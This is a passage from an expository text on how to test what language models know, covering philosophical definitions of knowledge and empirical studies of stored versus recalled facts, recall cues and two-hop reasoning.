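Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to detect luck. Someone who guesses afresh among four options each time will get nine or more out of ten right in only about one in 34,000 sets of ten. But training may have left a model with an arbitrary preference for one option, which it will then choose every time, giving it a one in four chance of a perfect score.

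Soundness excludes lucky guesses, but a single wrong "Yes" to any statement makes an algorithm unsound. Soysal suggests that the algorithm should also be right in nearby worlds, a condition called safety. Safety applies to one statement at a time, as does sensitivity, which requires that the algorithm doesn't answer "Yes" in the nearest worlds where the agent uses it and the statement is false.

Neither safety nor sensitivity helps with arithmetic. A model that calls every number prime is right about 6,299 in every possible world, so it passes the safety test. It also passes the sensitivity test, because there is no possible world where 6,299 is not prime. Soysal notes a stricter kind of safety, which requires the algorithm to be right about similar statements too. The model fails this test because it wrongly calls 6,303 prime. This version is easy to apply, since a tester only has to ask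 about other numbers of about the same size.

For facts that could have been otherwise, sensitivity depends on what we count as algorithm and what we count as data, which Soysal does not discuss for language models. Suppose the weights are part of the algorithm and the prompt contains only a question about the capital of France. To test sensitivity, we keep the algorithm fixed and imagine that Paris is not the capital. The weights and the prompt are unchanged, so the model still answers "Paris" and fails the test. By this standard, a model with no access to outside sources does not know any fact it learned in training that could have been otherwise.

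If the weights are data, they can differ in the imagined case, so the result depends on which case we consider nearest. The model would probably pass if France had moved its capital long before training, but fail if the move came last week. To test this directly, a developer would have to train a second model on altered text.

A lookup table is a harder case than a guess because it can meet all of these conditions within its range. Suppose a model's weights contain a correct list of the primes below 10,000, copied from a reliable source, but no method for finding others. The model answers at once, and correctly, that 6,299 is prime and 6,303 is not. Soysal, who counts remembered theorems as knowledge, would count these answers as knowledge too. The list is a counterexample only to the further claim that the model can test whether a number is prime, and testing the model on numbers above 10,000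 would refute that claim.

A tester should therefore decide in advance whether the claim is about a fact or a method. Even then, someone could in principle build a table that covers every question the tester will ever ask. The answers alone would not distinguish this table from a method, so the tester would have to examine how the system produces them.

### Knowledge as internal structure

Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that tacit knowledge depends on how a model produces its answers. In Budding's example, a small network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One version has memorised every sentence separately. Another uses one shared mechanism for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower and a different one for all sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. The two versions may give identical answers, but only the second has tacit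 knowledge in Davies's sense.

Davies set three requirements for tacit knowledge:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings, as text does.
- Inputs that concern the same fact produce their outputs through a shared mechanism.
- Those inputs have some property in common that directs them to the mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the third requirement. A network represents "coffee" by slightly different numbers in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is common to every mention of coffee. Budding proposes requiring only that inputs with similar meanings have representations close to each other. Language models meet this weaker requirement because their representations group words by meaning and context.

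Testing the second requirement takes an experiment. If sentences about the Eiffel Tower share a mechanism, changing it should change the model's answers about all of them, but if the network memorised each sentence separately, a change should affect only one. Budding relies on work by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of an early language model, GPT-J, to change its answers about particular facts, for instance so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model mostly gave the new answer to paraphrases too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same.

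Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed answers that should have stayed the same. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits to the layers where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. This weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism, because an edit may override an answer without changing the mechanism that produced it.

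Tacit and algorithmic knowledge can each occur without the other. A chatbot that refuses all questions about medicines may still have a shared mechanism for a fact about a drug, and a network that has memorised every test sentence can answer all of them without a shared mechanism. Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge, since a speaker may follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it.

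We can keep the algorithmic definition despite Budding's argument. Soysal points out that we can express conditions on knowledge as conditions on the agent's algorithm, such as a requirement that it not rely on false intermediate steps. We could also require a shared mechanism. That would be worthwhile if we wanted to predict how a model will handle new wordings or respond to an edit, but it is unnecessary for a claim about what the model answers within its budget.

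### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

In 2024 Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly professional philosophers and computer scientists, what they count as knowledge. They recruited respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about knowledge from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

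| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| True belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Something basic that we can't define in other terms | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that results from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps in making correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

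A correct answer within a budget is closest to true belief, so about half of the philosophers would require more before calling it knowledge. The most popular definitions add a justification or an intellectual virtue, and both exclude lucky guesses. The low score for predictions may partly reflect the survey's use of the word "useful", which Fierro and colleagues suspect misled some respondents.

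Asked whether the language models of 2024 had knowledge, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. The 38 computer scientists were split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no, a difference of about one person. More respondents, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought language models could have knowledge in theory.

Fierro and colleagues also propose a test for each definition except the one that treats knowledge as basic. They try three of the tests on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the statement "platypuses are mammals". For true belief, they follow the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a guess is not a belief because a belief has to fit with other beliefs. To pass, the model must accept the statement and everything that follows from it, and accept nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3 failed because it answered that platypuses are mammals,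 have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs.

This test is too strict because it requires belief in every consequence, which brings back logical omniscience. Ola would not know that her school has 6,299 students, since she doesn't believe that the number is prime. The contradiction is also weaker than it looks. People who say "mammals don't lay eggs" often mean only that mammals generally don't, so "Do any mammals lay eggs?" would have been a fairer question.

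The test for justified belief also requires a source in the training data or a correct line of reasoning. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3 to explain step by step, it listed features that platypuses share with other mammals and added that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are egg-laying mammals. The researchers counted this as a pass. When asked directly, the same model had denied that mammals lay eggs, so its access table needs separate rows for short answers and explanations. A good explanation also doesn't prove how the model reached its answer, since a chain of thought need not reflect the underlying computation.

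For the definition based on predictions, the tester checks only relevant consequences and accepts a few errors. Llama-3 passes this test, which is the most practical of the tests and the closest to existing research, although most of the philosophers rejected the definition behind it. The definition based on intellectual virtue is the most popular with philosophers and the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to its source in the training text, then using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones. They leave open what would count as intellectual virtue in a language model.

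## How can a test tell a missing fact from a failure of recall?

Suppose a user asks a language model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but the model names another band. The fact may be missing from the model's weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled for this question. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, whereas a failure of recall may need only a better prompt or time to reason.

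Facts of this kind are convenient for testing because a model can't work them out. If it correctly answers Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk, it has almost certainly either recalled the answer or guessed it. In terms of the testable gap, the ordinary budget is a short answer to a plain question. The reference procedure is an aid to recall, such as the passage where the fact appeared, a list of candidate answers, time to reason, or the answer's first letter. All of these except time to reason also give the model information that the plain question lacks, so the tester has to check whether the model recalled the fact or used the help to guess.

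### The fact in its original context

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for stored facts by recreating the conditions in which a model probably learned them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Each fact connects two things, such as a band and a club. In the context tasks, the model sees the page's text until just before the second one appears, usually about 100 words. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing item.

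The recall questions come without any context. Two direct questions ask for the item that came second on the page, and two reverse questions ask for the item that came first. The model responds to every task and question eight times, and another model grades the responses. A pass means that more than half of the gradable responses are right. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two context tasks.
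- A model knows a fact if it passes all four recall questions.

They test knowledge both with and without "thinking", which is their word for reasoning before the answer. They never allow thinking in the context tasks, because a model that reasons might infer the missing item from other facts. The results sort each fact into one of five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
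|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without thinking even though it had failed both context tasks. Calderon and colleagues attributed these cases to noise.

The study covered 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models when it appeared in February 2026. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know even with thinking, over 70% were recall failures, and the proportion was higher for stronger models. Small models more often lacked the fact. In the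 Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

The context could inflate these figures, since a hundred words about a band may let a model guess the club. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only facts that a reader could not easily guess from the text. The result for Gemma 3 1B also suggests that the text seldom makes the answer easy to guess, because that model passed a context task for at most 15% of the facts. A stronger model may guess better, though. A tester could measure how often a model guesses correctly by running the same tasks on events after its training ended, since it cannot have stored those facts.

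### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found that recall was worst for obscure facts. They compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded almost as many of the obscure facts (94.5%) as of the popular ones (99.5%), but without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure facts to a lack of storage capacity. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that today's best models have stored most of these facts but fail to recall them.

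Part of this contrast may come from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had an independent 96% chance of passing each test for popular facts and an 89% chance for obscure ones, with or without the context. It would pass at least one of two tests for 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the obscure ones, but all four for only 85% and 63%, which are almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates. The effect is smaller in practice because real tests of the same fact are not independent. Still, a fairer comparison would require the same number of passes for encoding as for knowledge.

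In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. Many explanations assumed that training stores a fact in only one direction. In the 2026 tests, 12 of the 13 models still did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier.

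Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the association in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall. The multiple-choice result only weakly supports this. A model given a list that includes "Oasis" can check each band in the forward direction, by recalling where that band first played. Elga and Rayo's Jack, who cannot say who lives in 23-H, could use the same method to pick Beatrice Ogden from a list of names. The gains from thinking are better evidence that a model can produce the answer from what it has stored, since thinking adds no names from outside. However, a model that thinks can also list some bands and check each one forwards, so even these gains do not show that it stored a reverse link.

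### Ranking answers the model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge by how well a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They say the model knows the fact perfectly if this share is 100%.

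The result depends on how the tester computes the scores. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability that it would generate the answer, or that it would generate "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe trained to judge answers from the model's internal states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does.

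Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is misleading because BMW has an engine called the B58. The candidate answers for the model Gemma 2 9B were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of writing them got three pairs right, ranking by the probability of "True" got five, and ranking by the probe's score got all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

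They ran this test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average its score was 40% higher than the best external one, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

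For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the true answer never appeared in the samples, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer. That figure fell to 7.2% when the count included only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. This limits how much sampling more answers can help. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have been 32% if the true answer had always been among them.

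These cases show recognition, because Gekhman and colleagues supplied the answer that the model had failed to produce. Recognition is also easier when the list is short. A random ordering of the six Volvo answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in 15. The 9% should therefore be compared with the rate expected from random ordering, which depends on how many different wrong answers were listed for each question. The average scores do not have this problem, because a random ordering gets half of the pairs right however long the list is. As with any probe, it is also unclear whether this one finds the fact in the model or contributes something itself.

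Some facts seem accessible only through a model's internal states. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model might also produce these facts in its text if the prompt resembled the context where it learned them. If so, some of this knowledge seems hidden only because people asked plain questions.

### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning is a cleaner reference procedure than a list or a passage, because everything the model writes comes from its own weights and the question. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. We would expect this difference if thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. Thinking also made the models' repeated answers to a question more consistently correct. Calderon and colleagues therefore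 concluded that the recovery was not mainly due to thinking making answers more varied, and so making one of them more likely to be right.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Thinking to Recall*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They asked each model 2,000 factual questions, most of which required only one fact, sampled up to 100 answers to each, and calculated how often at least one was right. Reasoning improved this figure for every model, often by more when they allowed more answers. This means reasoning brought out answers that repeated sampling without it hardly ever reached, rather than only making likely answers more likely. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that breaking problems into parts was not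 the main reason for the gain.

Extra computation explains some of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the reasoning mode on. This filler adds only parallel computation, like the rows of dots that He and colleagues tested. On the first set, performance rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

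The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model named the tenth king when given the list of earlier kings, but the seventh when given filler of similar length. Across both sets of questions, these short lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The researchers removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the answer itself could still appear in a list. Some lists may therefore have worked partly like a multiple-choice test with options the model had generated.

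Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer if some of those facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts were correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the effect, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. They estimated that keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy on the first set from 27.9% to 31.3%.

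A single run with reasoning may underestimate what a model can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. Such models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming, but it improved their recall of trivia. If a model fails a question with its default reasoning, the tester should try other instructions before concluding that the model can't recall the fact.

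### Supplying the first letter or token

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear how it begins. Two studies from late 2026 gave language models the same kind of hint. *Knowing Without Naming* gave six models dictionary definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the word. It counted a failure only if all 21 attempts were wrong. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the correct word was "unilateralism". When told that the word begins with *u*, it gave the correct word in all 20 further attempts.

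Across the six models, when a model was given the correct first letter, it named 61.6% of the English words it had previously failed to name. With the correct first character, the figure for Chinese words was 34.3%. The models would have named some of these words anyway with more attempts, so the researchers also repeated the original question 20 times without a cue. This recovered 11.2% of the English words and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. The cue therefore added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese.

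In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models on factual questions instead of definitions. They started each model's response with the first token of the correct answer, as a cue, and let the model continue. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. The cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of the errors and turned 5.5% of the correct answers into errors.

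The two rates are not directly comparable. Sok and colleagues counted a question as an error after one wrong answer, so their figures include questions the model might have got right on a second try. *Knowing Without Naming* started from 21 failures and subtracted the effect of trying again, which better measures the cue's contribution.

### Recall or a better guess?

Sok and colleagues describe the main problem with cues using the 1900 Olympics. Someone who hears that the host city begins with P can guess Paris without ever having learned the fact. A cue narrows the possibilities, and a model that knows many cities can pick a plausible one from those that are left. The researchers behind *Knowing Without Naming* tested several explanations of this kind:

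| Control | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% of English and 1.3% of Chinese words recovered, fewer than with no cue | Any hint would have helped |
| Use only English definitions that human judges agreed fit a single word | The cue still added 50.5 points | The cue only chose between several acceptable words |
| Cue an invented word | Models produced it once in 3,196 cases | Models build a word from the letter and the definition |
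| Cue a real word that fits the definition as well as the correct one | The correct word came out 29 points more often in English, but only 1 point more often in Chinese | In English, any stored word that fits the definition and the cue comes out equally often |

These controls do not rule out one explanation, that a model searches its stored words for one that matches both the definition and the letter. Such a search would explain why the model fails with invented words, since the prompt requires a real word, and why wrong letters make results worse. Only the last control is evidence against this explanation, and the English result comes from 44 definitions, with a margin of error from 8 to 48 points. So the cue shows that the model has stored the word and can connect it with the definition, but not that it had the word ready and merely failed to say it.

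This may not matter much for a definition, since a model that can match the word with its meaning knows what the word means. It matters more for a question such as who first played at the Boardwalk, because a model could combine the letter O with general knowledge of British bands and arrive at Oasis without having stored anything about the gig.

Sok and colleagues therefore compared cues that carry similar amounts of information. A random first token, or a plausible but wrong one, made the models less accurate, and a general opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. Starting the response is therefore not enough to help. They also looked at questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices. Its advantage over the best of the model's own candidates was about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with that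 token, and 14 to 16 points when two to five answers did. If the correct token worked by giving the answer away, its advantage should have been largest when only one answer began with it.

The study's most careful control used two cues for each question, the start of its correct answer and the start of another question's answer. Both answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and the model had assigned both starts about the same probability. If a cue helped only by narrowing the choice of answers, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This rules out answer type and prior probability as the whole explanation. But the incorrect start could never lead to a right answer, so a model with only a vague idea of the topic might also be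 more confident after the correct one. The result is evidence that the models had stored some information about the question, but not necessarily the fact itself.

Sok and colleagues also tested whether models could correct their errors by reasoning, which supplies no part of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 reasoned attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded reasoning from their test for encoded facts, so Sok and colleagues are wrong to describe this as the same criterion. The overlap does show that models can often reach the same answers without outside help, though some of these successes may have been lucky, since one right answer in 16 attempts was enough.

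Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction. In *Knowing Without Naming*, when the models failed to produce a word, they could usually pick it from a list of four. The researchers then replaced the correct word with a wrong one that suited the definition. In 28% to 41% of cases, the models chose this substitute in at least three of four orderings of the list. They chose the correct word, when it was listed, 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the substitute, so they were doing more than eliminating bad options. Still, a tester who compares multiple-choice scores only with the 25% expected from blind guessing will overestimate what a model has stored.

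The same researchers ran their cue test on 300 items of another kind, covering capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications. The correct cue recovered 2% of the items that a model recognised but could not produce, and a wrong cue recovered 1.3%. This seems to conflict with the large effect that Sok and colleagues found for factual questions. The difference may come from the items, since knowing the first digit is little help with a multiplication, or from the cue, since a token often contains several letters. Until someone runs both methods on the same questions, researchers should not apply a rescue rate from one kind of material to another.

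Even a genuine rescue does not give users a way to get the answer, because the tester must already know the answer to supply its beginning. Sok and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by having Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the search gained little because the model usually scored its own wrong start higher. A cue can therefore help diagnose an error, but showing that an answer was obtainable from the model requires a procedure that works without the answer key.

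### Can models report that they almost remember?

If models could report that they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it, testers would not need cues. *Knowing Without Naming* tests this by letting models reply with the word, with "TOT" (for "tip of the tongue") if they feel they know it but cannot retrieve it, or with "DK" if they don't know it. If "TOT" replies are useful, models should give them more often for words they later recognise in the multiple-choice test than for words they don't.

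The models' tip-of-the-tongue ("TOT") replies did not distinguish missing words from failures of recall. When the researchers asked right after rejecting a model's wrong answer, the odds of a "TOT" reply were 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones (margin of error 0.75 to 1.50). How often a model gave this reply depended mostly on its model family. In a wider comparison using the 1,503 English definitions, Mistral-7B said "TOT" 1,468 times and Gemma 3 27B four times, although they recognised 521 and 364, respectively, of the words they had failed to name. The way of asking also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 70B replied "TOT" only 10 times when asked in a new conversation, but did so for 78% of the words it recognised but had failed to name when asked just after a wrong answer.

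Measurements of the model did better at predicting whether it would fail at all. In pairs of one word that a model named and one that it failed to name, the model's sampled answers varied more for the failed word 73% to 81% of the time. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer being correct worked about as well. The models' ratings of their own confidence from 0 to 100 did little or no better than chance. None of these methods could reliably tell a recognised failure from an unrecognised one. A probe on a model's internal states predicted its failures less well than the failures of the other five models did, so the probe may mostly detect that a word is difficult.

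Models can sometimes act on how much they have stored without stating the amount. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, then asked them for all of one person's entries. The smaller models produced a seemingly random number of entries. Larger ones, given enough training data, learned to stop at the right number, and longer diaries did not cause more errors. The experiment shows that a model can learn to match its output to what it has stored. However, these were older models with at most 3 billion parameters, and their training included thousands of worked examples of the task, so the result does not show that a chatbot without such training would do the same.

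## How can a test measure what a model can derive from facts it holds?

Someone who doesn't know which band first played at the Boardwalk cannot work it out, but many other facts follow from simpler ones. Nikola Tesla died at the age of 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. Anyone who knows both facts can work out which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, even if they have never seen the answer. A language model that answers the two simpler questions correctly but can't answer the combined one is much like Ola, who knows the number of students but has no way to work out that it is prime.

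Under Soysal's time threshold, we should expect such cases, because an agent may have time to recall either fact but not to recall both and combine them. Soysal doesn't discuss language models, but the same reasoning applies to them. In a single forward pass, a model uses some of its layers to look up Tesla's age, and only the layers after that can look up the element.

### The same facts with different budgets

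In the basic test, the tester picks a conclusion that follows from two premises, checks that the model gives each premise when asked for it alone, and then asks for the conclusion while varying the computation allowed. Researchers call a question that requires combining two premises a "two-hop" question. In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a measure called the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it gets both premises right.

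Suppose a model knows both premises for 80 out of 100 questions. If it immediately gives the right conclusion for 20 of those 80, the gap, meaning the share of the 80 it fails to answer correctly, is 75%. If it gets 76 right after writing out its reasoning, the gap falls to 5%. The 20 questions for which it lacks a premise should not count, because it can't derive the conclusion without both premises.

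| Budget | What it adds | A control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Nothing beyond one forward pass | Confirm that the model wrote no hidden reasoning |
| Filler text or a repeated question | More computation in parallel | Try several kinds of filler |
| Chain of thought | Results of earlier steps that the model can read back | Replace the chain with filler of the same length |
| Several samples | More chances to be right | Measure how often guesses succeed |
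| Tools | Computation or information from outside the model | Make sure the tool can't supply the conclusion by itself |

Guessing matters most when the tester allows several samples. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of 20 independent guesses will be right 64% of the time. If the model can use tools, the test measures what the model and the tools can do together. A company may want to know this about an AI agent with a calculator, but a search engine might return a page that contains the answer, so the model would not need to derive it.

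A tester can also let the model reason, stop it after 100, 500 or 2,000 tokens, and require an answer at each point. The resulting accuracy curve may understate what the model can derive within each limit, since a model that would normally write 2,000 tokens may spend the first 100 restating the question. Asking the model to be concise does not reliably solve this. With Qwen3-14B, that instruction shortened the reasoning but did not consistently raise accuracy at the same cut-off.

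### One question and its controls

For the question about Tesla and radon, a careful tester would go through these steps:

1. Ask how old Tesla was when he died, in several wordings, and require an immediate answer. If the model needs to reason before it can recall the age, it may fail the combined question because of recall alone.
2. Ask which element has atomic number 86. Asking for the atomic number of radon is not a substitute, because models often recall a fact better in one direction than in the other.
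3. Ask the combined question and let the model reason. If it fails here, it may have misunderstood the question.
4. Ask the combined question again and require the element's name with nothing before it.
5. Ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which "a famous inventor" died. If the model often says radon, its correct answer about Tesla may be a guess.
6. Replace Tesla with Charles Darwin, who died at 73. The answer should change to tantalum.
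7. Check whether the training data could have contained the conclusion itself.

The last and hardest step is to rule out that the model reached the answer without combining the facts. Asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model could find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono, but so many texts mention Ono together with the song that it could also go straight from the song to Ono. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" because the country appears near Johansson's name in many texts, or because it is a common answer. The study therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

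A developer can search the training text for such pairs, but an outsider usually can't and has to choose pairs that few people would have had a reason to mention together. Tesla and radon are a better pair than "Imagine" and Ono, but the Tesla question has appeared online as an example, so later models may have seen it and a new question is safer.

The tester can also change a premise by adding "Suppose Tesla died at 79" to the prompt. A model that derives its answer should now answer gold, while one that has only stored the conclusion would still answer radon. This variant doesn't test whether the model can recall Tesla's age at death, because the prompt supplies it.

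### Two facts learned separately

Researchers can rule out shortcuts almost completely by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

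The training set contained 693 such pairs of facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the models also trained on the two-step question, with and without written reasoning, so that they could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the two facts, and Balesni and colleagues tested them on the two-step questions.

All four models had learned the premises, and they answered the two-step questions well when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance, and Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question.

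One possible cause is the order in which a model stores its facts. If the model looks up Russ's wife in layer 20 but stores her birthplace in layer 10, it finds her name too late to use it. This can't be the whole explanation, because if training placed facts at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50% instead of zero. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama's earlier layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. They also trained it to represent the spouse's name internally while it processed the question, but this didn't carry over to people outside the training questions.

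Llama did better, answering some two-step questions correctly, when both facts had appeared in the same training document and when both were in the prompt among 10 unrelated pairs. Balesni and colleagues count both results as successful composition. The shared-document result is weak evidence of composition, though, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to connect Russ directly with Showing, as they suggest themselves. The prompt result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't involve recalling facts from the weights.

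The best evidence that Llama could combine facts came from pairs in which only one fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for the year in which that person's favourite language first appeared. Llama had learned about Scala in its original training, but no text could have linked the fictional person to that year. Over 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the natural fact about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. If errors on the two facts were independent, it could recall both for about 64% of the questions, and it combined them in nearly a third of those cases.

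This result changed the paper's conclusion. The first version, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), stated in its subtitle that models trained on "A→B" and "B→C" fail to learn "A→C". The 2025 revision concludes that language models are "undeniably capable" of two-step reasoning without writing out the steps. It also warns that failures caused by an artificial training set-up can be as misleading as successes that come from shortcuts.

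Nobody has fully explained why one natural fact makes a difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a newly learned fact yields Hay's name in a form that works as the output of one lookup but not as the input to the next. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads it as ordinary input. But they acknowledge that they can't explain why models succeed with mixed pairs.

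### Longer chains of natural facts

Later models can combine two facts that they both learned in their original training. One set of questions uses ages at death, atomic numbers, the order in which US states joined the union, and award winners. A two-step question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A three-step question might ask for the day of the month on which such a winner was born. The models had to answer immediately, either straight after the question or after filler text that counted from 1 to 300:

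| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% and 3.9% at best. No model did clearly better than chance with four steps.

The controls make it unlikely that these results come mainly from shortcuts. The links between the facts are arbitrary, and always choosing the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason, so the questions were fair. Gemini's figures are less certain because users could not switch its reasoning off. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but it could not completely rule out reasoning that the service did not return.

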